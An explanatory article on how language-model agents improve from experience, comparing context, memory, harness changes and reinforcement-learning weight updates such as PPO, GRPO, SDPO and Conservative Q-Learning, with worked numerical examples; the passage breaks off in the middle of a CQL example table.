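# Updating weights or learning in context: how language-model agents improve from experience

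## What can change when a language-model agent learns from experience?

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task over several steps. It calls a tool or acts in some environment, reads the result, and acts again until it finishes or runs out of time. Examples include coding assistants that edit a repository and run its tests, and assistants that answer questions by querying a company's database. Most of what such an agent can do comes from training, which sets the model's weights, the billions of numerical parameters used to compute its output. After release, the weights usually stay fixed. *Learning on the Job* (2026) observes that, in practice, agents do not become more capable while deployed.

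Developers can use an agent's experience to train the model's weights further. They can also leave the weights alone and change the context, the text the model reads before it produces its next output. Or they can change the harness, the program around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions and determines when it stops. Any of these changes counts as learning if the agent does better on later tasks because of earlier ones. They differ in cost and in how long the improvement lasts.

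### An unfamiliar database

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that illustrates the options. An agent answers 40 questions in sequence about a database of Amazon product reviews. It has never seen the database and gets no description of the ten tables, which cover office products, electronics and musical instruments. The columns have cryptic names, such as `prc` for price and `vrf` for verified purchase. Prices are in whole cents for electronics and in dollars for the other two groups. One column, included only to mislead an agent that explores carelessly, holds an outdated average rating for just 30% of the office products.

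For each question, the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries. A correct answer earns 1 − (queries used ÷ 15), and a wrong answer earns nothing. Question 8 asks how many verified purchases the electronics data contains. An agent that already knows the right table and the meaning of `vrf` needs one query and scores 0.93. An agent that starts from nothing needs two or three, for a score of 0.87 or 0.80. That difference is small, but an agent that forgets that electronics prices are in cents can lose the whole reward on a question. After question 20, the database gains a new column with updated electronics prices. The old column remains, so a query based on the old lesson still runs without an error but returns the wrong prices.

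Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that uses numerical scores to improve behaviour, has a standard vocabulary that applies here. Each question is a task. The state is everything true of the world at a given moment, in this case the full contents of the database and the number of queries left. The agent sees only part of the state, through observations such as the rows a query returns. An action is whatever the model outputs next. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides actions into plain text and tool calls, which fetch information or alter the environment. A reward is the score an action earns, and a trajectory is the record of one whole attempt, with its observations, actions and outcome.

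The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the database test, every reward before the final answer is zero, so the agent gets a single reward for the whole sequence of queries, and that reward does not show which query was useful.

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in a situation. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) writes an agent's policy as π_θ(· | c), where θ is the weights and c is the context. Under this definition, changing the context changes the policy even with the same weights, so an agent can improve its policy without training. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds the harness as another variable, h, and looks for the pair of weights and harness with the highest expected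 reward.

### Where the lesson can go

Suppose the agent has just discovered that electronics prices are in cents. The easiest response is to keep the conversation, or a note taken from it, in the context for the next question. The lesson takes effect immediately, but the text takes up space in the context, and the model has to process it again on every later question.

Bajaj (2026), in *Measure Learning at Steady State*, measured both effects on a longer job of the same kind, with 174 questions asked in a fixed order about one Formula 1 database. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, an agent that kept its whole conversation needed about one query per question over the last 40 questions, while an agent that started a fresh conversation for each question needed about five. But the retained conversation grew from roughly 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) to 95,000, and the run cost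 $9.92 in total, compared with about $4.50 for fresh conversations. It was only a little more accurate, with 74 correct answers compared with 65–67. Bajaj also tried summarising the conversation automatically whenever it passed 25,000 tokens. This limited its size but raised the total cost to $12.73, partly because the summaries needed extra model calls. The exact ratios deserve little weight because they come from one retained-conversation run on one database, but a conversation that is kept whole will grow with each question.

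A memory system can keep the context from growing by storing experience outside it and fetching only what the current question needs. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) describes a system that does this with a graph, so the amount of text the model reads stays constant as examples accumulate. The hard part is then choosing the right notes and discarding stale ones. Asawa and colleagues report that leading systems often retained early, incorrect assumptions about the database even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

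Training stores the lesson in the model's weights instead of its context. The agent attempts many questions, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes the actions in the successful ones more probable. A common method is GRPO, an online method that scores each attempt against others at the same task. If training works, the model divides electronics prices by 100 without needing a reminder in its context. The drawback is that the model also uses the same weights for every other task. According to the history in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), researchers reported in 1989 that training a neural network on new material could overwrite what it had learned before. This problem is usually called catastrophic forgetting.

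Training can also damage a model's ability to learn later tasks. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, used reinforcement learning to train a model on mathematics and then on fact-checking. Its fact-checking accuracy fell to about zero within 40 training steps and stayed there, although the original model could learn the same task. *Learning on the Job* adds more ordinary obstacles, which are the need for training infrastructure and for a new round of evaluation and safety checks after every update. These obstacles alone probably rule out weight updates for many organisations.

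Changing the harness alters the procedure around the model but not the model itself. For the database, a developer could make the program list every table and its columns before each question, convert cents to dollars in the results, or refuse an answer until the agent has run at least one query. Another model can also write such changes. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, an automated search could rewrite the instructions, the format of tool results, the feedback after a tool call and the rule for stopping. A harness can also include a coordinator, a component that decides which model or operation acts next. Harness changes persist as code and apply to every later question. They help only as far as the model can use them, since clear table listings are little help to a model that writes bad SQL.

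The border between context and harness is partly a matter of convention. *Continual Learning Exam* counts stored memories and skills as part of the harness's state, while Tiwari and colleagues group prompts, tool definitions and harness code as "fast weights", as opposed to the slow weights inside the model. It is usually enough to distinguish text that the model reads from code that runs around it. A memory system includes both, because code selects which stored notes the model reads.

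### Online, on-policy and in deployment

Discussions of training a model's weights often conflate three properties: whether the learner collects new attempts, which policy made the attempts, and when training happens.

In online reinforcement learning, the agent makes new attempts during training, and its weights change in response to them. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of logged trajectories. For example, a company might have six months of queries that an older assistant ran on its database. If that assistant never tried dividing a price by 100, the log contains no evidence about what would have happened, and an offline learner cannot try it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats these untested alternatives as what makes offline learning harder. They are also why offline methods are conservative, giving low value or low probability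 to actions that the data does not support.

Data is on-policy if it comes from the policy currently being trained, and off-policy if it comes from any other. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call the policy that collected the data the behaviour policy. They point out that online training can be off-policy, because many systems keep old attempts in a replay buffer and train on a mixture from several earlier versions of the policy. Offline training is off-policy almost by definition, since even a log of the model's own attempts stops being on-policy once an update changes the weights.

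When training happens is independent of both. Most reinforcement learning on language models happens before deployment, but some systems train on live use. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates its autocomplete model from users' reactions to its suggestions. To get on-policy data, Cursor has to release each new version and collect users' reactions to it, a cycle that took 1.5 to 2 hours when the company described it. Interactions with its coding agent, Composer, are longer, and Cursor reports that user feedback arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) also trains during deployment, but with a replay buffer, so each attempt can contribute to more than one update. A company that retrained every night on a fixed log of the day's conversations would be doing offline training during deployment.

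*Continual Learning Exam* uses "online learning" more loosely, for any setting where attempts, feedback and updates alternate, even if the only update is a new note in memory. An agent can learn online in this sense with its weights frozen.

### Adapters and the distance a model has moved

Training all the weights of a large model takes a great deal of memory, so many of these experiments train a LoRA adapter instead. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. A model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices, and LoRA leaves each original matrix W untouched and adds a correction:

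W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

Here B and A are thin matrices, r (the rank) is their narrow dimension, and α sets the scale of the correction. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, which Mirtaheri and colleagues use, B and A together hold about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. B normally starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at the start of training. Because the original weights never change, one server can keep many adapters in memory, which would allow a separate adapter for each customer's database.

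*LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full training in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even at rank 1, the lowest possible rank. The explanation is that a reward carries little information. If each attempt yields about one bit, right or wrong, then 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for a model with 8 billion parameters has 3 million parameters. Supervised training, where the model learns to reproduce example text, provides far more information per example, and there LoRA did worse than full training once the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity.

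A small adapter limits how many numbers training adds. It does not limit how far behaviour moves, and for that researchers use KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log(p(x)/q(x))

The sum runs over every possible output x. Suppose that at some point in the database task the original model runs another query with probability 0.5 and answers immediately with probability 0.5. After training, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the divergence from the original model to the trained model is 0.51. It would be 0 if training had changed nothing. The divergence from the trained model to the original is 0.37. Papers differ on which direction they use, so their KL figures are not always comparable.

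KL divergence from the original model may predict forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained models on a new task and then tested them on unrelated older abilities. The divergence, measured only on the new task's prompts, predicted how much the older abilities had suffered. A fitted curve explained 96% of the variation for a small image classifier and 71% for language models. Such a predictor would be useful because nobody can retest everything a large model once knew. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends the measure as a practical tool, though the 96% it quotes is the image-classifier result. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link across its own models, methods and datasets, with a correlation of 0.52 (about 27% of the variation). In some cases, a larger divergence did not bring more forgetting. KL divergence looks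 like a reasonable early warning, but it does not replace testing the older abilities that matter most.

### What a comparison has to hold fixed

The same lesson can often go in more than one place, so the natural way to choose is to give each route the same experience and see which helps more. Asawa and colleagues measure the benefit as gain, which is the agent's reward on a question with its accumulated experience minus its reward on the same question without it. This separates learning from the ability the model had at the start. Mirtaheri and colleagues score the agent's first attempts at each task before those attempts can enter the context or change the weights, so a good score has to come from earlier tasks.

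It is hard to give different methods equal experience, because a note can come from one attempt, whereas GRPO needs several attempts at the same task to compare. In their question-answering experiments, Kim and colleagues used 18,946 questions to train the weights and only 256 to search for a better harness, then compared the methods by the number of attempts each had used. The gain also depends on how it is measured. On Bajaj's database, retained context was a large success by number of queries, a modest one by correct answers and a failure by cost.

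Existing results also favor different methods. In the tests of Asawa and colleagues, keeping the full history did better than most of the dedicated memory systems, but they did not test any method that updates weights. Fallah and colleagues compared weight updates with in-context learning on an adversarial task, and found that weight updates carried over better to later scenarios and caused less forgetting. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports that for a model with 9 billion parameters, a LoRA adapter alone reached the same level as an improved harness, so at that size one could replace the other. In *SIA* (2026), a separate model decides after each run whether to rewrite the harness or train the weights. Making that choice requires knowing how much each option improves the agent given the same experience, data and compute.

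## How does online reinforcement learning change the weights?

Online reinforcement learning updates the weights to make the actions in an agent's better attempts more probable. The main algorithms differ in how they calculate which attempts are better and in how much a single update can change the policy.

### From the policy gradient to PPO

The aim is to raise the expected return. Nobody can differentiate a database or a scoring program, so there is no direct way to calculate how a small change in the weights would change the reward. Policy-gradient methods get round this by differentiating only the model's own probabilities. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a common estimate of the gradient, which is the direction in which to move the weights:

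ĝ = average over t of [ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) · Âₜ ]

Here aₜ is the action at step t and sₜ is the situation in which the agent took it. For a language model, the action is normally one token and the situation is the context up to that point. The term ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the weights that raises the action's log-probability fastest. The advantage, Âₜ, estimates how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual result from the same situation. The update makes the action more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

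REINFORCE, one of the earliest of these methods, uses the return minus a baseline as the advantage. Suppose the database agent scores 0.80 on a question where it usually scores 0.75. Without a baseline, the update would reinforce every action in the attempt, including the wasted queries, with a weight of 0.80. Subtracting a baseline of 0.75 reduces that weight to 0.05. A baseline that does not depend on the action makes each gradient estimate less noisy without changing the average gradient. Zhang and colleagues still list noisy gradients, inefficient use of data and sensitivity to the learning rate (the size of each update) among REINFORCE's weaknesses.

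The formula also assumes that the current policy chose the actions, which stops being true after one update. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets several updates from each batch of attempts by tracking how far the policy has moved since it collected them:

ρₜ = πθ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

J_PPO = average over t of min( ρₜ·Âₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Âₜ )

The ratio ρₜ is the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1−ε to 1+ε with the nearest end of that range. With ε = 0.2 and an advantage of 1, raising the ratio from 1 to 1.2 improves the objective, but raising it further does not. With an advantage of −1, the objective stops improving once the ratio falls to 0.8.

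The minimum matters when an update has moved an action's probability in the wrong direction. If a bad action has become more probable, with a ratio of 1.5 and an advantage of −1, the unclipped term is −1.5 and the clipped term is −1.2. The minimum is −1.5, so the gradient still pushes the probability back down. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes the result as a pessimistic bound on the unclipped objective. Clipping does not strictly limit the ratio, because all actions share the same weights and an update for one can still change the ratio of another.

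PPO normally computes its advantages using a critic, a second network that learns to predict the return from each situation. For a large language model, the critic is often another model of similar size, which needs additional memory and compute to train.

### GRPO and the group of attempts

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which drops the critic. The model attempts the same question several times, and the average reward of those attempts serves as the baseline. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) writes the advantage of attempt i in a group of G as:

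Âᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The rest of the objective resembles PPO's:

J_GRPO = average over i of [ (1/|oᵢ|) · Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ·Âᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Âᵢ ) ] − β·KL(πθ ‖ π_ref)

In these formulas, rᵢ is the reward of attempt i and |oᵢ| is its length in tokens, so dividing by |oᵢ| makes the inner sum an average over tokens. The last term penalises divergence from a reference model, usually the model as it was before training, and β sets the penalty's strength. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, standard GRPO includes this term in the loss, though many later versions leave it out.

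Suppose the database agent makes four attempts at a question and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the successful attempt an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73 and each failure −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update makes every token of the successful attempt more probable and every token of the failures less probable. Some versions skip the division, which leaves advantages of 0.75 and −0.25. The division gives extra weight to rare successes, so one success in eight attempts has an advantage of about 2.65.

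If all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. The rewards then contribute no gradient. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts includes both successes and failures is 1 − pᴳ − (1−p)ᴳ. At a success rate of 1%, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts include both. GRPO therefore works best on tasks that the agent sometimes solves, and developers often filter their training tasks accordingly.

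### Credit assignment over many turns

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If the agent runs six queries and answers correctly, the update reinforces all six, even if only the fourth revealed what the column `vrf` meant. Over many attempts, this error in assigning credit partly averages out, because useless queries appear in failures as well as successes. Longer trajectories require more attempts for this to happen. A team at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory points out in *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) that the effect of a wrong early tool call may appear only many turns later, and that an agent can stop too soon and still give a fluent answer.

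One remedy is to reward partial progress. For its tool-use training, the Shanghai team had a language model check each trajectory against a list of requirements, and used the share it met to rank the failures:

Aᵢ = Aᵢ(outcome) + 0.5 · Aᵢ(progress), with the second term only for failed attempts

A near miss then incurs a smaller penalty than a hopeless attempt. Successful attempts get no progress bonus, since they already meet every requirement.

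The group comparison also requires every attempt to start from the same state. If one attempt begins with a fresh database and another begins after someone has deleted a table, the difference in reward is weak evidence about the agent's choices. In a test environment, a developer can give each attempt its own copy of the database and the same context, but an agent that has emailed a customer or changed a live system cannot return to the starting state and try seven alternatives. With a single attempt, the group mean is that attempt's own reward, so the GRPO advantage is always zero.

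### When the world cannot be reset

A critic offers a baseline without repeated attempts. If V(sₜ) is its predicted return from a situation, the simplest estimate of an action's advantage is:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 before a query and 0.8 after the query reveals the meaning of `vrf`. With γ = 1, that query has an advantage of 0.3, although its immediate reward is zero. PPO usually combines such estimates over several steps using Generalized Advantage Estimation, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes. This can credit the right turn, but only if the critic predicts well, and learning to predict the outcome of a half-finished coding task may be nearly as hard as learning to do the task.

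*REINFORCE++* (2025) removes the critic and normalises advantages across the whole training batch instead of across one question's attempts, so one attempt at each of 1,024 different tasks is enough. But the baseline no longer adjusts for difficulty. If four different questions produce rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, the calculation is the same as for four attempts at one question, but the success may have come from the easiest question. These errors should average out with enough varied data. They are smaller in a batch of similar tasks and severe with only a handful of unrelated live tasks.

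A replay buffer, like the one in Fallah and colleagues' deployment system, lets the model learn more from each resource-intensive attempt, but the data becomes stale as the policy changes. If the current model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% lower than the old model did, the ratio of new to old probability for the whole trajectory is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. PPO and GRPO avoid such extreme ratios by using a separate one for each token. This keeps training stable, but it doesn't correct for the fact that the current policy might rarely reach the later situations in the trajectory.

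Training on slightly stale data can be worthwhile. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with one update per batch and GRPO with four. With the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, the four-update version reached 74.5% on chemistry questions within five hours, while the one-update version reached 63.4%. On biology questions, the four-update version trailed after one hour, 35.1% to 49.8%, but led after five, 59.9% to 49.8%. Other training settings may have contributed to these differences.

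Data can also become stale when the environment changes. After the database in the earlier example gains its new price column, an old successful trajectory still shows a query on the old column earning full reward, and no probability ratio can correct that. If the old questions are still valid, a developer can generate new answers to them instead. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reruns prompts from earlier tasks through the current model, keeps the answers the model is most confident in, and mixes them into the next task's training data. This is easy for questions that need only a written answer, and harder for tasks that require restoring their old environment.

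### SDPO: learning from predictions made with feedback in view

A reward of zero does not explain what went wrong, while an error message often does. SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), the method that Hübotter and colleagues introduced, uses the model's ability to learn in context to turn such text into a weight update:

1. The model attempts a question x and produces an answer y, without any feedback in its context.
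2. The environment returns feedback f, such as a runtime error. If another attempt at the same question succeeded, f can include that solution.
3. The program puts the question and the feedback in the model's context and runs the model over the original answer again. The model generates no new text. At each position, the program records the probabilities that the model now gives to the possible next tokens.
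4. An update moves the model's probabilities without feedback towards those with feedback.

The model with feedback in view acts as the "teacher", and the same model without feedback acts as the "student". The loss is:

L_SDPO = Σₜ KL( πθ(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ stopgrad[ πθ(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) ] )

Here y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before position t. The stopgrad operation treats the teacher's probabilities as constants. Without it, the update could also reduce the loss by making the teacher's probabilities independent of the feedback.

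In SDPO, a token's effective advantage is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with feedback to its probability without feedback. The advantage is zero if feedback leaves the probability unchanged, and about −2.1 if feedback cuts it from 0.8 to 0.1. In one example, the model wrote a Python function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." When the model recomputed the probabilities of the tokens in its answer with this feedback, they changed most where the code had included n. SDPO can therefore penalise only a few tokens in an otherwise sound attempt, where GRPO would penalise all of them.

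On LiveCodeBench programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated attempts. SDPO can learn from a single failed attempt if the environment returns useful text. When the environment returns only a score, SDPO needs a successful attempt at the same question to show the teacher, so it learns nothing when every attempt fails. In tests with score-only feedback, SDPO still averaged 70.2% against GRPO's 66.6%, though GRPO scored higher on biology with both models tested.

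SDPO depends on the teacher making good use of the feedback, and its gains grew with model size. Training was more stable when the teacher was a slowly changing average of recent versions of the model. *MulFeRL* (2026) uses this kind of teacher in its own implementation of SDPO.

### A multi-turn agent after supervised training

Most of these algorithms were first shown to work on single answers. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* applies online training to much longer tasks. The Shanghai team first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, on about 100,000 example trajectories averaging 45,000 tokens each.

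The team then trained specialist models for different kinds of work. The search specialist went through its own SFT and then GRPO on about 2,000 questions. The team selected these by having the SFT model try each question five times and keeping those it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each training step used 32 questions and eight attempts at each, with up to 300 tool calls per attempt. The reward combined a language model's judgment of the answer with a bonus for correct formatting and penalties for repeated or excessive searches.

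In the last stage, the general SFT model attempted tasks from every field, and the specialist in each task's field supplied target probabilities for each token. This is on-policy distillation, which resembles SDPO but uses a separate model as the teacher.

| Benchmark | Original model | After SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web research) | 61.0 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 59.8 | 95.2 | 96.0 |
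| XBench-DS-2510 (deep research) | 77.0 | 88.0 | 86.0 |
| MLE-Bench-Lite (machine-learning engineering) | 24.2 | 39.4 | 43.9 |
| VitaBench (multi-turn tool use) | 26.0 | 37.3 | 38.8 |
| MatTools (materials-science software) | 21.0 | 37.0 | 47.1 |

The final model beat the SFT model on 15 of 16 benchmarks, by an average of 4.5 points across all 16. On the four search benchmarks, the average gain was only about one point, after SFT had already added nearly 18. These gains cannot all be attributed to reinforcement learning, because the last stage also drew on a science specialist that had received only supervised training. For long searches, most of the improvement seems to have come from supervised training on good example trajectories.

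### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Training can cause forgetting, and it can also reduce a model's plasticity, its ability to learn something new. These are separate problems, because a learning rate of zero would prevent forgetting but leave the model unable to learn anything.

Forgetting can occur even when the training tasks stay the same. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) collected the successful attempts from GRPO runs and used supervised learning to train fresh copies of the starting model on them. One copy was trained on the attempts in their original order, and another on the same attempts shuffled. For each problem, the team measured how far the final success rate had fallen below its best level during training. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on programming, the average fall was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3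 with the shuffled one. Because the data was identical, the extra forgetting was caused by the order in which reinforcement learning had produced it.

GRPO's equal-reward problem can make such losses permanent. If the model stops solving a problem, every new attempt fails, the advantages are all zero, and the problem drops out of training. In the supervised experiment, replaying earlier successes reduced forgetting in all six task-model combinations, although first-attempt accuracy fell in three of them. When Shen and colleagues added replay to reinforcement learning, final accuracy was similar or better. Replay is most useful when the current policy has made an old success improbable, but a clipped objective would give that success little weight. Their replay term raises its probability directly.

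The same lack of contrast may contribute to loss of plasticity. A policy that has narrowed to a few actions will make similar attempts at a new task, and if all of them fail, there is no success to reinforce. This could help explain the result of Tiwari and colleagues, whose model's accuracy on a second task fell to zero and stayed there, but there may be other causes.

Efforts to prevent forgetting can themselves reduce plasticity. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models that handle images and text on a series of five reasoning tasks. Standard reinforcement learning still caused substantial forgetting. GRPO's KL penalty did not prevent it, and made new tasks harder to learn. The penalty compares the new and old policies on the current task's inputs, so it resists the changes that the new task needs without checking behaviour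 on the old ones. Luo and colleagues derive a bound on the change in old-task performance:

|change in expected reward| ≤ B·√(H·D/2)

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum number of tokens, and D is the average divergence per token, measured on the old task. With rewards from 0 to 1, 1,000 tokens and a divergence of just 0.0001, the bound allows the reward to fall by 0.22. The proposed alternative penalises changes to the weights that changed most during earlier tasks, which reduces forgetting without storing old data.

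### Does on-policy training protect old abilities?

In "RL's Razor", Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT because it trains on the model's own outputs. They compared GRPO with SFT on mathematics, science questions and tool use with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and on a robot task with another model. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. At similar performance on the new task, GRPO kept more of the old abilities, even without an explicit KL penalty.

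Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with right-or-wrong rewards, policy gradient converges to the successful policy closest to the original, measured by KL divergence from the trained model to the original. Suppose a database question has two valid queries, and the original model writes the first with probability 0.6, the second with 0.1, and a wrong query with 0.3. Reinforcement learning can remove the wrong query and leave the other two in the same proportions, about 0.86 and 0.14, which gives a divergence of 0.36. If every SFT example uses the second query, the model must put all its probability on that query, and the divergence is 2.30.

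GRPO also differs from SFT in learning from failures, so the team tested four methods on the science task, using either the model's own answers or answers from elsewhere, each with and without failures. Both methods that used the model's own answers caused less forgetting, so learning from failures did not explain the difference. In a small image-classification test, SFT on labels chosen to minimise KL divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so fresh attempts were not essential to reducing forgetting. The language-model experiments used moderate-sized models and did not cover online training with old data from a replay buffer.

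By the same reasoning, SDPO could forget more than other on-policy methods. If the feedback shows a solution that uses the second query, the teacher may favour that query even though the first was equally good. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) derives this extra divergence mathematically, but its conclusion about forgetting assumes that forgetting follows KL divergence.

Later work supports part of this account. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared SFT with RL on science questions, using Qwen models of the same size, and found that SFT learned faster but disrupted more of the internal circuits behind existing abilities. However, in a small experiment, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) found that models whose outputs had drifted almost equally far, by a measure other than KL divergence, kept 83% and 95% of their old performance, so distance alone did not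 explain the forgetting.

The strongest challenge to the idea that on-policy data limits forgetting is evidence that the learning rate matters more. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small models to imitate larger ones, and varied which model generated the training attempts independently of the other settings. At the lower of two learning rates, average performance on unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Whether the small or large model generated the attempts made much less difference. This experiment isolates the effect of on-policy data better than a comparison of GRPO with SFT, but it does not test reinforcement learning directly.

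Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found much the same for SFT. On a tool-use task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced new-task accuracy by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points more of the model's general abilities. In another case, where earlier work had found that SFT caused far more forgetting than GRPO, better training settings let SFT match GRPO on the new task with essentially no forgetting. Poor tuning is a less obvious explanation for Shenfeld and colleagues' results, since they did compare many settings. On-policy training probably makes forgetting easier to avoid, but it now looks neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding it.

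The choice of training examples can matter more than the training method. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model 20 invented facts, one after another, and then asked about the first 19. The model answered 27–31% of the questions correctly after on-policy distillation and 13% after off-policy distillation. With supervised fine-tuning, it scored 46% when each fact came with 24 varied examples and 1% when the training repeated the same statement. In a further test, the model learned an early fact and then went through ten later updates. Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the early one from about 8% to 46%, while using them for the early fact itself did not help the model retain it.

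## Why must offline reinforcement learning be conservative?

An agent that learns online soon finds out when it has overrated an action, because it takes the action and gets a poor reward. An agent that learns from a fixed log can't test its estimates this way, so wrong estimates for actions missing from the log stay wrong. The standard way of learning from logged data picks out the highest of these estimates, which conservative methods are designed to prevent.

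### Q-values and the Bellman target

Most offline methods estimate a Q-value, written Q(s, a), which is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and follows its policy from then on. They do so because a critic that predicts only the return from each situation cannot be used to compare the actions available there. If the Q-values are accurate, the agent only has to choose the action with the highest one to act well.

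Each step in a log supplies a situation s, an action a, a reward r and the next situation s′. Q-learning trains a network to bring Q(s, a) close to the Bellman target:

target = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The target adds the reward just received to the highest value the network currently gives any action in the next situation. Repeated training carries a reward at the end of a trajectory back to the earlier steps. It also lets the learner combine parts of different attempts, which researchers call stitching. For example, if one logged attempt found the right table but then failed, and another reached the same point and succeeded, the early steps of the failed attempt still get a high value.

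The maximum covers every possible action, including those that no logged attempt took. Suppose the database agent has to report an average rating and has just found the reviews table. At this point, the assistant that produced the log queried the individual reviews 80% of the time and answered from what it already had 20% of the time. The network values these actions at 0.6 and 0.4. The assistant never used the column of outdated ratings, which would give a wrong answer and earn nothing, but the network values that action at 0.9. The query that led to this point earned no immediate reward, so with γ = 1 its target is 0.9 when it should be 0.6. Later passes carry the inflated value back through earlier steps, eventually reaching the start of the trajectory.

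This happens even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose several unlogged actions are each worth 0.5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. The higher of two such estimates averages 0.6, and the highest of ten averages almost 0.7. As Levine and colleagues explain, training then steers the policy towards actions whose estimates are too high, and the errors build up with each round of updates.

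A standard online algorithm can fail completely when it learns only from a fixed log. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports results for one such algorithm, soft actor-critic, on logs of expert behaviour from three simulated walking robots. On a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100, it scored between −1.9 and 0.7, while imitating the log scored above 100 on all three. The paper also compares predicted values with the returns the policies actually earned. On one log, taking the lower of two networks' estimates, a common safeguard, still gave values that were 3.7 million too high. Taking the lowest of twenty reduced the excess to about 24,000.

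### Conservative Q-Learning

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), the method that Kumar and colleagues introduced, adds a penalty to the usual loss. In its most common form, the loss is:

L_CQL = α · average over s of [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Σₐ π_log(a | s) · Q(s, a) ] + ½ · average over (s, a) of (Q(s, a) − target)²

Here π_log(a | s) is the share of logged attempts that took action a in situation s, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The log-sum-exp term behaves like a smooth maximum, so reducing it lowers the highest values most. The next term raises the values of logged actions in proportion to π_log(a | s). The last term is the ordinary Bellman loss.

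For each action, the gradient of the penalty is the action's softmax share, exp Q(a) / Σ exp Q, minus its share of the log. One step of size 0.5 on the penalty alone, with α = 1, changes the three values in the database example as follows:

| Action | Value before | Softmax share | Share of log | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query the individual reviews | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Answer immediately | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
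| Use the outdated column | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.69 |

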